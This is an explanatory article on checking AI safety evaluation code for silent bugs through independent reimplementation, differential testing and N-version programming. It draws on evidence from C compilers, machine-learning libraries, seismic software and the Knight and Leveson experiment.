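# Independent reimplementation as a check for silent bugs in AI safety evaluation code

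## How safety evaluation code produces a claim and how it can fail unnoticed

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can or will do something harmful, such as helping a user build a weapon or breaking into a computer system. AI companies, government institutes and outside testers run these evaluations and cite the scores when they argue that a model is safe enough to release, or that it needs more safeguards. A program called the evaluation harness sends tasks to the model, runs any tools the model calls, collects the outputs and computes the score. A mistake in the harness can change the score without stopping the program.

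One way to look for such mistakes is independent reimplementation, in which a second person or team writes the evaluation again and someone compares the results. The idea is older than AI evaluations. *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) lists Airbus, Intel and the statistics company SAS among the organisations already running versions of a program against each other. The method finds less when the second author makes the same mistakes as the first.

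### From prompt to published sentence

The *Tutorial* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, includes a short hacking test that shows most of the parts of a safety evaluation. The task data are a set of challenges, each with some files and a hidden string called a flag. The environment is an isolated Linux system where the model works. Model settings determine which model is tested and how it generates text. An agent loop lets the model reason, run a shell command or Python code, read the output and repeat, for at most 30 messages and three submitted answers. The scorer, which decides what counts as success, passes an attempt if the flag appears anywhere in the submitted answer. Aggregation turns the passes and fails into a success rate.

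Each of these parts can alter the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, compared four public code libraries that administer GPQA-Diamond, a science test of 198 multiple-choice questions. The libraries use different prompts, and their default temperatures, which control the randomness of the model's answers, range from 0 to 1. These differences had no statistically significant effect on this simple test. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that needs an agent loop, changing only the loop and tools moved one model's score by up to 15%. Some model providers also returned empty or cut-off answers, which a harness can easily record as the model's failures. On one route to the open model gpt-oss, the setting for reasoning effort never reached the provider correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels.

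Some evaluations fit a statistical model to the scores. NIST, the US standards agency, used a family of regression models to estimate the uncertainty in 22 AI models' scores on three benchmarks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the evaluation group METR fits a model to agents' results to estimate a "time horizon", which is how long a human takes on tasks that an agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate. Because the time horizon is calculated from the fitted model, a mistake in the fitting code would change the published figure even if the scorer had marked every task correctly.

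The last step is to state a claim in a report. OpenAI separates claims about what a model can do when testers push it hard, claims about how well safeguards resist attack, and comparisons between models. The same run may support one kind of claim and not another. In one set of hacking tests by UK AISI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. It would have been wrong to conclude from the 10-million-token run that the model could not do the task, even if the code had no bugs.

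### Silent bugs

A silent bug is an error that produces a plausible but wrong result with no crash, warning or failed test. The term comes from work on the libraries that programmers use to build neural networks. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, part of Google's TensorFlow library, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. In one of them, a user trained a model to 100% accuracy, saved it, immediately reloaded it and got 50%. The user knew the accuracy should still have been 100%. Without such a reference point, users may not notice the error or may blame their own code, as Tambon and colleagues note.

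Silent bugs can last for years. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, found 31 new ones in PyTorch, a library used in much AI research, and 74% had been there for more than three years. They attribute the difficulty of finding such bugs to the lack of a general oracle, a trusted source of the correct output. Anyone can look up the correct answers for a function that tests for leap years, but for most programs, *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) explains, the correct outputs are unknown and laborious to work out by hand.

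Errors in evaluation results are especially hard to notice because testers run evaluations to learn a number that nobody has. If a payroll program pays someone a negative salary, the error is obvious. If a harness wrongly reports that a new model complies with 7% of harmful requests, the figure looks plausible, and readers take it as a finding about the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a protocol from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI bodies from ten governments and regions, warns that bugs can affect results in ways that aggregate statistics do not immediately show. It advises testers to check that their early results are broadly consistent with scores from the developer or other published evaluations. This check helps with a well-known benchmark but does little for the first test of a new model on a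 new danger, where no earlier score exists.

### An invented example

Suppose a harness sends a model 500 harmful questions, and the model complies with 50 of them. The specification, the written description of what the evaluation should do, defines compliance as giving the harmful help requested. As a shortcut, the programmer wrote the scorer to treat any answer that begins with an apology as a refusal. Fifteen of the 50 harmful answers begin with an apology but then give the instructions. The scorer therefore counts only 35 harmful answers, and the reported compliance rate is 7% instead of 10%.

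The program finishes normally. The usual 95% confidence interval for 35 in 500 is about 4.8% to 9.2%, which excludes the correct figure because the interval accounts only for chance variation, not for mistakes in the code. Such mistakes can also reverse a ranking. If a second model complied 40 times and never apologised, it would score 8% and look more dangerous than the first, though it is actually less dangerous.

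Some safety evaluations detect refusals by searching answers for set phrases. One of the two scorers in *SafeSteer* (2026), a paper on safety training, labels an answer a refusal if it contains any of 18 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I apologize" and "illegal". *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 of 76 papers on red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful output from a model) used some form of refusal-phrase matching. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), three authors labelled 200 answers by hand. The paper's pattern matcher agreed with their majority label 80% of the time and found more refusals than they did.

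A language model used as the scorer can be misled by the same words. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added an apology to the start of one of two identical answers and asked 11 models which was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, but most of the models favoured the answer with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and one of them, Command R, leaned the other way. Even so, a team reimplementing the scorer could replace the phrase list with a language model, share no code with the original, and still miss many of the same 15 answers.

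The error can also make a model look less safe than it is. Wan and colleagues ran eight scorers on the same 1,040 answers, which one author had also labelled by hand. Phrase matching missed 7 of the 48 answers labelled as successful attacks but wrongly counted 27 others, so its total was too high.

Scorers can disagree even when neither has a bug. Wan and colleagues separate errors, such as a scorer that flags a refusal because it mentions bombs, from differences over what harm means and from choices about where to set the cutoff on a scale. In the invented case, the apology rule is a bug because it departs from the specification. If the specification had told programmers to count every apology as a refusal, the code would be correct, but the 7% would still mislead, and a second programmer who followed the specification would also get 7%.

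### Three ways to repeat an evaluation

"We repeated the evaluation" can describe different amounts of new work. The least is to run the same code again. The model answers again, so the second run measures chance variation, but the code still applies the apology rule and will again produce a figure near 7%. A reader may even trust the figure more after seeing it twice.

A port is a version moved to another framework by someone who reads, and often copies from, the reference implementation, which is the code originally published or used for the evaluation. METR made this kind of change when it moved from its older framework, Vivaria, to Inspect, and it re-evaluated models afterwards. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes porting on a larger scale. Volunteers bring published evaluations into a shared collection of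 more than 70, run leading models on part of the data, and investigate if the score deviates from the reference result by more than 5%. A port replaces the code for calling the model, running the environment and logging, but it would probably keep the list of apology phrases unchanged. If a volunteer noticed the mistake in that list and fixed it, the score would move away from the reference, which would count against the corrected version in this check.

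That is the right check for some purposes. Vouk and McAllister point out that programmers who compare an old version with its port want to know whether porting broke anything, so errors shared by both matter less. The check is misused when someone cites agreement between a port and its original as evidence that the original was right.

A clean-room reimplementation is written from the specification alone, without sight of the original code. Its author has to decide again what counts as a refusal, so the new version may not repeat the apology rule. The two versions can still share errors in the data they use. GPQA-Diamond shows how, though its rewrites are not strictly clean-room. Epoch AI reports that practitioners no longer use the original code and typically write their own. They all reuse the same questions and answers, so a wrong entry in the answer key would affect every version.

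### Voting and comparison

One way to use several versions of a program is N-version programming, which runs independently written programs for the same specification and takes the majority output. It suits a system that must act immediately and can't wait for an investigation. The output is right only if most of the versions are right on that input. If two out of three scorers contain the apology rule, they outvote the third on all 15 answers, and the reported figure is again 7%.

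Differential testing gives the same inputs to several implementations and treats every disagreement as something to investigate. It needs no majority, so two versions can be enough to expose a fault, whether only one is faulty or both have faults that show up in different places. Someone still has to find out which version is wrong. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) lists this difficulty among the method's main limits.

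Vouk and McAllister give a formula for the chance that a single test input exposes a failure. It simplifies to

P(detection) = P(at least one version fails) × (1 − γ)

where γ is the probability that all versions return the same answer, given that at least one has failed. In the invented example the first scorer fails on 15 answers. Suppose a second scorer has a 90% chance of making the same mistake on each. The chance that the two disagree at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. A vote does far worse under the same conditions. Add a third scorer with no fault at all, and the majority still gets 13 or 14 of the 15 wrong on average.

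The advantage shrinks quickly as γ approaches 1. At 99% the chance of any disagreement falls to 14%, and at 100% it is zero, however many questions there are. The calculation also overstates the advantage by treating the 15 answers as independent, since two programmers who write the same faulty rule will both get all 15 wrong.

Most safety scorers give a final output of yes or no. Vouk and McAllister note that when only two outputs are possible, any two versions that are wrong on the same input must agree, even if their faults are unrelated. Comparing intermediate values, such as the phrase that triggered a refusal label, gives more chances to detect the faults.

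Comparing totals can also hide disagreement about individual answers. In the test by Wan and colleagues, the annotator labelled 48 of 1,040 answers harmful (4.6%), and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 (5.6%). Someone who saw only the percentages might call them close, but the tool and the annotator agreed on just 13 of the harmful answers. The tool missed the other 35 that the annotator had labelled harmful and flagged 45 that the annotator had not.

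The same data show how well comparison can work when it is done answer by answer. The eight scorers agreed on 928 answers and split on 112, and those 112 contained 39 of the 48 labelled successes. One scorer, Llama Guard 3, missed only three successes, so all eight can have wrongly rejected at most three. However, these scorers worked in very different ways, and some of the splits reflect different ideas of harm. Comparison misses more when the versions have more in common. For example, comparing the same operation on a CPU and a GPU could not detect 96% of the silent bugs that Zhang and colleagues found in PyTorch.

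Researchers usually don't read the cases on which the versions agree. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on a defence against the removal of safety training, compared a keyword matcher with a language-model judge on 500 harmful prompts. The two agreed on 88% of the prompts for one defence and 65% for another. The researchers read the disagreements by hand and assumed the agreements were correct, so if both detectors had labelled an answer wrongly, the error would have remained in the count.

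## The view that a second implementation exposes errors

The strongest evidence for writing a program twice comes from fields where competing teams had already written their own versions. Researchers compared rival C compilers, machine-learning libraries and oil-exploration software, and found bugs that ordinary testing had missed, in some cases for years. Safety evaluations share only some of the conditions under which these comparisons worked.

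### How differential testing works

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at Digital, an American computer maker, tested C compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run. The engineers had no oracle, meaning a reliable way to tell whether a compiler's output was correct. They could check that the output had not changed since the previous version, but that helps only if the previous output was right. They therefore gave each program to several compilers and examined only the cases where the results differed or something went wrong.

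The process starts with a generator that writes random inputs. Random characters make poor tests because a compiler rejects them before most of its own code runs. McKeeman's team worked up through seven levels of input quality, from strings of characters to grammatical programs and finally to programs that ran, obeyed the rules of C and printed enough of their results to reveal differences between compilers. Even the crude levels found some bugs, such as a compiler that could not read a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros.

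A control program then sends each test to every compiler, on different machines if necessary, and sorts the results. If the compiler under test crashes or never finishes, the test has probably exposed a bug. If every version runs to the end but the outputs differ, the control program saves the test for the engineers to examine. If the outputs agree, it discards the test.

Some differences are false alarms, because the C standard leaves certain results to the compiler, so two compilers can differ without either being wrong. To exclude these, the team regenerated each suspicious program with checks around its arithmetic and discarded it if it had broken the standard's rules. They also printed decimal numbers to only a few digits, so that rounding differences would not count.

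A failing test program typically had 500 to 600 lines, far too many for a developer to study, so the software then shrank it. At each step it deleted a statement, replaced a variable with the number 1, or tried one of 21 other simplifications, and kept the change if the failure was still there. This could take 10,000 or more compilations and usually left a few lines.

Finally, a person reads the short version and decides which compiler is at fault. With three or more compilers, the first guess is that the one that disagrees with the majority is wrong. McKeeman suggested that its developers should either fix the bug or prove the majority wrong.

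The engineers found new bugs every day they used the method. Most were in the rival compilers that Digital used for comparison, but a significant number were in Digital's own. Developers still disliked the method and complained that no real user would write programs like the tests. McKeeman recommended it mainly for software with few known bugs, because a team that already has a long list of bugs gains little from finding more.

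### C compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, took this approach much further. They spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. A version of the widely used compiler GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux translated one short function as if 1 were greater than 255. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reported bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release.

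Csmith's main technical achievement was avoiding false alarms. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding two integers whose sum is too large to store, for which a compiler may do anything. It also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between options, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. A test program that depended on any of these could produce different outputs from two correct compilers.

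Csmith avoids some of the hazards by never generating certain kinds of code, such as functions that call themselves. For others, it works out which parts of memory each new piece of code might read or change, and discards the piece if it could be unsafe. Where safety depends on values known only when the program runs, Csmith adds a check, such as a test for overflow before an addition. Each finished program prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its global variables. If the same program prints different checksums when built with two compilers, at least one of the compilers has a bug.

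Yang and colleagues never saw a majority of compilers agree on a wrong answer, or even two unrelated compilers produce the same one. They contrast this with a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers who worked independently made many correlated errors.

John Regehr, who co-wrote Csmith, offered an explanation in a blog post. Each compiler converts C into its own internal language and then rearranges the result so that it runs faster. Most of the bugs were in that later stage, where the programmers of different compilers are solving different problems. Regehr guessed that in experiments like Knight and Leveson's, more of the difficulty lay in implementing the specification itself, so programmers were more likely to make the same mistakes. He had half expected to find an error that several compilers had copied from a standard textbook, but none turned up.

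Some bugs were closer to the specification. CompCert's developers have mathematically proved much of the compiler correct, but Csmith found six bugs in an unproved part that handled C's rules for converting between number types. These were mistakes about what C programs mean, but no unrelated compiler gave the same wrong answers. This suggests that careful teams can avoid sharing even some errors of this kind.

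Yang and colleagues checked failures by hand, but they would have missed any program on which every compiler printed the same wrong checksum. Csmith also skips the places where a shared misreading is most likely. It avoids the parts of the standard that allow several answers, and it does not test some obscure features, where Regehr thought correlated failures might well exist.

He gives one example in which most compilers agreed with each other but not with the standard. He read the 1999 standard as defining the remainder when the smallest possible integer is divided by −1, but most compilers treated the operation as undefined, and the committee was changing the next standard to match them.

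Because the checksum can take many values, two compilers can both fail on the same program and still print different numbers. The finding is therefore that compilers did not give identical wrong answers, which is weaker than finding that they never failed together. Two yes-or-no safety scorers that are both wrong about the same item must give the same answer, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

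### Machine-learning libraries

Two correct implementations of the same neural network can give slightly different outputs because their libraries round decimal numbers at different points. An exact comparison would flag almost every output as a mismatch, so researchers have to choose a tolerance.

Pham, Lutellier and colleagues (2019), in *CRADLE*, compared three libraries: Google's TensorFlow, Microsoft's CNTK, and Theano. Keras could at that time run the same trained network on any of them. CRADLE, their tool, ran 30 trained networks on 11 datasets. For a network that classifies images, it scored each image by where the correct label came in the network's ranked guesses:

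score = 2^(5 − rank) if the correct label is in the top five, and 0 otherwise

distance = |score with library A − score with library B|

In one test, a network running on TensorFlow ranked the correct label for a picture of a petri dish first, which scores 16. On CNTK, the same network labeled the picture an analog clock and left the correct label out of its top five, which scores 0. The distance between the two scores was 16, the maximum. CRADLE flagged a pair of libraries if at least one image reached a distance of 8, which happens when the correct label drops from first place to second. Pham and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one that caught the most inconsistencies without false alarms. They then checked that the choice held across different subsets of the networks.

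CRADLE flagged 361 inconsistencies and grouped them into 104 distinct patterns, all of which the researchers traced to seven bugs. Another five bugs caused crashes. All 12 bugs were real, and the tests that came with Keras had caught none of them. But a count of disagreements can greatly overstate the number of bugs, and sorting the disagreements took the researchers an hour or two per bug.

The petri dish error came from a misplaced bracket. A common step in neural networks divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The CNTK version divided by √(variance) + ε. The bug also affected a network that identifies dog breeds, but that network's overall accuracy was 29.9% with both libraries because their disagreements about individual dogs cancelled out. When Pham and colleagues compared overall accuracy instead, counting any difference, however small,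 they missed 35 of the 340 inconsistencies that CRADLE had found in classification networks.

In another case, a bug in how TensorFlow handled the edges of images happened to make a network label a picture of bananas correctly, while the same network running correctly on CNTK labeled it as tennis balls. Anyone who assumed that the library that gave the right label was free of bugs would have concluded that the bug was in CNTK.

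To find the source of a disagreement, CRADLE compares the two runs layer by layer. It calculates how much the gap between them grows at each layer:

growth = (gap after the layer − largest gap entering it) / (largest gap entering it + 0.0000001)

A sharp rise points to the function that introduced the error. One run involving the misplaced bracket made 781 function calls, too many to inspect one by one. For four of the seven bugs, the first function CRADLE highlighted was the one the developers later fixed.

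A more recent tool compares single functions instead of whole networks. Duan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing*, matched 2,563 functions across seven libraries. They first ran each matched pair on an ordinary input and dropped the pairs that disagreed. In 184 pairs, both functions ran normally but gave different results, and none of these differences was a bug worth reporting. Either the functions had different defaults or purposes, or the difference was harmless rounding.

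For the remaining functions, the tool searched for inputs that made the outputs differ, including infinities and extreme values. It counted a numerical difference above 0.001 as a disagreement. This gave 109 candidates, of which the researchers reproduced and reported 72. Developers have confirmed 25 of these and fixed 23 of the confirmed bugs. Another six reports had some other outcome, and 41 are still unanswered. Developers have therefore confirmed 81% of the reports they have settled, but only 35% of all the reports. In one confirmed case, TensorFlow returned infinity where the correct answer was about 3.83.

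Duan and colleagues also tested how much their tolerance mattered. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 would have missed eight of the 68 non-crash cases, and lowering it to 0.0001 would have missed none. But they reran only cases they had already found at 0.001, so the test cannot show how many more cases a stricter tolerance would flag.

Other researchers have chosen different thresholds. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025) uses 0.15 when comparing whole networks, the highest value among earlier methods, to avoid flagging random variation. Developers also don't always agree that a reported difference is a bug. In *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026), PyTorch's developers rejected one report because they regarded the difference as normal for two numerical libraries. But of the 104 bugs reported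 in *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025), which compared two ways of running the same code, developers confirmed 93 and rejected only five. Researchers chose which disagreements to report, so the share of all disagreements that are bugs is probably lower.

A second implementation was a much more useful check when a different team had written it. Duan and colleagues could rerun 50 of their cases on both a CPU and a GPU using the same library. The two sets of results matched every time, even though another team's library had given a different answer.

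All of these tools look for bugs by comparison, so their results can't show which bugs comparison misses. The 77 silent bugs that Tambon and colleagues collected from Keras users are more useful here, because users found them during their own work. The largest group, about 30%, were wrong calculations. One was in the function that evaluates a trained network, which processed data in batches and gave each batch's average error equal weight, whatever the batch's size. With three examples split into a batch of two and a batch of one, and average errors of 10 and 9, Keras reported (10 + 9) / 2 = 9.5. The correct figure is (10 × 2 + 9 × 1) / 3, or about 9.67. A second programmer who averaged over all the examples would have got a different number, and comparing the two results would have exposed the bug.

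Other silent bugs would be harder to catch this way. About a fifth only made Keras display wrong or misleading information, which comparing numerical outputs would not reveal. A few gave a network the wrong structure, and Tambon and colleagues consider it an open question how to compare structures between libraries that build networks differently. Comparing two releases of the same library avoids that difficulty but misses any bug that both releases contain.

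### Seismic software and clinical trials

Seismic software is more specialised than compilers and machine-learning libraries, which have huge numbers of users who report problems. Oil companies use it to turn recorded echoes into pictures of rock layers, and nobody can look underground to check the pictures. The companies that write the software keep their code secret from competitors, so several have implemented the same published algorithms independently.

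*How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (Hatton and Roberts, 1994) reports an experiment that ran the same data through several of these packages. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes the set-up for nine of them, each with around 750,000 lines of code. The packages applied 14 published algorithms in sequence, and the researchers compared their outputs after each one. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and the exact value of every setting. Every company had a quality system and a written testing policy.

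The packages' outputs agreed to about six significant figures at first but to only one or two by the end, although geologists needed three to place a well reliably. Disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. Some packages had shifted the data by one or two positions, which suggests the common mistake of counting from 0 in one place and from 1 in another. The researchers corrected these shifts before measuring the other differences, so the published disagreement leaves out some of the most obvious errors.

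Differences alone don't prove there were bugs, since the packages could have rounded numbers differently. The better evidence is that their results moved closer together each time someone found and fixed a fault, as Hatton reports in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*. Some of the faults had gone unnoticed through many years of use. He adds that nobody could say what the results were converging on, because the true answer couldn't be determined. If all nine packages had contained the same mistake, fixing other faults would have brought their results closer together without removing it.

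The seismic packages and the compilers existed before anyone thought of comparing them, but in clinical-trial statistics people write the second version purely as a check. In this practice, called independent double programming, one programmer produces the datasets and tables for a trial's report, and another produces them again from the same written analysis plan without looking at the first one's code. Software compares the two sets of results, and the programmers investigate any differences until the results match.

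Double programming comes closer to a clean-room reimplementation of a safety evaluation than anything else in this section. No one appears to have published the rate at which it catches or misses errors. Drug companies evidently think it is worth paying for, but that is weaker evidence than a list of confirmed bugs. It can also miss an error when the second programmer settles a difference by adopting the first one's reading of the plan, because the tables will then match even if that reading was wrong.

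### How far safety evaluations meet the same conditions

A disagreement between implementations is most informative when the specification allows only one answer. Csmith ensured this by avoiding every ambiguous part of the C standard, and the seismic researchers needed 46 pages to come close. Some parts of a safety harness meet this condition, such as checking whether a hidden flag appears in a submitted answer or calculating the success rate from a list of passes and fails. Fitting METR's time-horizon model also meets it, once the specification states the formula and the data. For this code, a second implementation should expose errors about as well as it did for Keras.

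A specification can be ambiguous even about simple arithmetic. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 400 questions about weapons and 30 of 100 questions about hacking, and the specification calls for "the average compliance rate". One programmer divides 50 by 500 and reports 10%. Another averages the rates for the two categories, 5% and 30%, and reports 17.5%. Neither has made a mistake, but comparing their results shows that the published number depends on a choice the specification left out. Definitions of harm and refusal leave much more room for interpretation.

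The comparisons also relied on giving every version the same input and getting repeatable output. Pham and colleagues tested only networks that were already trained, because training involves chance. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so two complete harnesses can get different scores even when neither has a bug. Testers can largely avoid this by saving the transcripts from one run and running both scorers on them. Then any difference comes from the scorers, provided the scorers give repeatable results.

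Testers can't use saved transcripts to check the code that writes the prompts, passes on the settings and runs the tools, because that code has finished running before the transcript is complete. They could instead connect both harnesses to a dummy model that always gives the same replies, and compare exactly what each harness sends. Even this would not have caught the gpt-oss fault that Epoch AI found if the setting was lost after it left the harness. Two harnesses that used the same provider would both have been affected.

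A second scorer can expose the errors that matter most even though many safety evaluations have only a few hundred questions, while compiler testers can run millions of programs. An error large enough to matter, like the apology rule, affects many answers, and a correct second scorer would disagree on every one of them. Much rarer bugs would probably be missed. In a run of a million random programs by Yang and colleagues, GCC 4.5.0 produced wrong code about 0.005% of the time. An evaluation with 500 questions would have only about a 3% chance of triggering a bug that rare, and the bug would hardly change the score if it did.

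The silent bugs in Keras support the same conclusion. Tambon and colleagues could identify the cause of 29, and none came from mishandling an unusual case. Such mistakes caused about 15% of the bugs in an earlier study of TensorFlow bugs in general. Small datasets are a problem mainly when they contain no example that triggers the fault. For example, a test with only English answers won't reveal that a scorer fails on French ones.

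Cost is a bigger obstacle. The compilers, libraries and seismic packages already existed, and large teams had worked on them for years. Most new safety evaluations have only one reference implementation, and someone would have to pay for a second. If the second version is written quickly, many of the disagreements will come from its own bugs. At Digital, too, most of the bugs were in the comparison compilers, but those were finished products that other companies maintained. An evaluation team would have to fix the second version itself before it could learn much about the first.

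Safety evaluations are least likely to meet the condition that most bugs lie deep in code each team designed for itself. If Regehr is right, that is why compilers rarely share bugs. A typical scorer is much shorter and has little internal machinery. Writing one mostly involves deciding what the specification means and turning that into a rule, such as treating an apology as a refusal. Two programmers can easily make the same choice, and the evidence from compilers is of little use in estimating how often they will.

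## The view that independent programmers make the same mistakes

The best-known evidence that separately written programs fail together is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). It tests the assumption that such programs fail independently, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely. This assumption is behind N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs and takes a majority vote among their outputs. Engineers were already using such programs in aircraft and railway signals, and estimates of their reliability were often based on the same assumption.

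*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows how much a system's estimated chance of failure depends on assuming that its programs fail independently. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs and vote once a second. If they fail independently, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing within an hour. Without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

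### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson had students in advanced computing classes write the same Pascal program without discussing it with each other. Nine programs came from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California at Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch a missile interceptor. It tested 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and combined the answers under rules that changed with each input. Every run produced 241 yes-or-no values, the last of which was the launch decision. Knight and Leveson counted a run as a failure if any value was wrong or the program crashed.

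The researchers tried to rule out other explanations for shared failures. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so they rewrote it. They answered students' questions only by email, and if a question revealed a general flaw, they sent the answer to everyone. They also gave the students a function for comparing decimal numbers, so that harmless rounding differences wouldn't count as failures.

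Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program, because a common set would have tended to remove the same faults from every version. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. Their oracle was a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%.

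The next step was to count coincident failures, in which two or more versions fail on the same input. If the versions have failure rates p₁ to p₂₇ and fail independently, then for any one input:

P(no version fails) = P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(exactly one fails) = P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

If the programs had failed independently, the failure rates that Knight and Leveson observed would have produced about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) also puts the expected number at 127, and it reports a similar excess in a 2026 repetition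 with AI coding agents.

Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than others. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together on 0.3 inputs in a million. They failed together 323 times, so version 20 failed every time version 8 did. Version 24, also from Irvine, failed 260 times, but never on the same input as a Virginia program. An evaluation team that commissions a single rewrite gets one such pair, and the average over all pairs is little help in predicting whether that pair will share many failures or none.

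### Shared faults and shared difficulties

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. In one case, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but cosines barely change near 0° and 180°, so a computer working with limited precision can treat two different angles as equal. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

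Another shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points can be either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. One version failed on 231 inputs as a result. Another failed on only 37, all among those 231, because the rest of its method was different.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures back to the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Other errors were apparently different but caused failures on the same inputs, because some special cases are difficult to handle in several parts of a solution. A reviewer who finds no shared mistake in two programs therefore can't assume that they will fail separately.

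The launch problem may also have exaggerated the effect. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that it often asks whether any one of many sets of points meets a condition. If one set clearly does, the answer is yes, and a mistake about another set makes no difference. Suppose two programs make such internal mistakes independently, at rates a and b, and that the mistakes affect the answer only on a share P₀ of inputs, where nothing else makes the answer yes. Then:

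failure rates = aP₀ and bP₀

joint failure rate = abP₀

joint failure rate / independent prediction = abP₀ / (aP₀ × bP₀) = 1/P₀

If P₀ is 0.1, the programs fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even though their internal mistakes are unrelated. Bishop estimates that this effect, known as error masking, could account for a factor of ten to a hundred in the launch problem, which he calls something of a worst case. A scorer that labels a conversation harmful if any answer in it is harmful can hide mistakes in the same way. Testers would find more of the mistakes in two such scorers by comparing their labels for each answer instead of each conversation.

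Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from the specification. Other experiments had less polished specifications and different results. Bishop reports that in a German experiment on reactor protection, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but so did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote another reactor protection program. When the researchers compared the finished programs, all the faults they found were due to gaps or ambiguities in the specification. Five of these faults were in only one version, and two were in two.

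PODS is probably closer to a safety evaluation, whose specification often leaves the meaning of harm or refusal open. Its results are fairly encouraging because most of the faults affected only one team's program, so comparing the programs could expose them.

### Why difficult inputs produce joint failures

*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) sets out a mathematical explanation that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. It starts with all the programs that people might write for a specification, each with some probability of being written. The chance that a program drawn at random from this population fails on input x is θ(x). A high θ(x) means that programmers find x difficult.

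The average of θ(x) over all inputs, E[θ], is the chance that a random program fails on a random input. Now draw two programs independently. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over inputs gives E[θ²], and because the variance of θ is defined as E[θ²] − (E[θ])²:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so two programs will on average fail together more often than that, even if the programmers never communicated and learned from different books.

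For example, suppose that θ is 0.001 on 99% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 1%. Then:

E[θ] = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599

(E[θ])² ≈ 0.000036

E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025

The two programs fail together about 70 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, which would be disastrous for a flight controller designed on that assumption. But when the first program fails, the second also fails about 42% of the time (0.0025 / 0.00599). In the other 58% of cases the second program is right, and comparing the two would show a disagreement.

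The 58% is an average over many possible pairs, and a single pair can be far from it. Suppose an evaluation contains ten of the difficult items, and the first program gets all ten wrong. If the difficulty comes from one misreading of the specification that half of all programmers adopt, the second program gets either all ten wrong or none, so there is a 50% chance that comparing the two programs reveals nothing. If programmers instead fail on each item for unrelated reasons, the chance that the second program also gets all ten wrong is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives the same joint failure rate in both situations. Misreadings are probably the more common problem in scorers.

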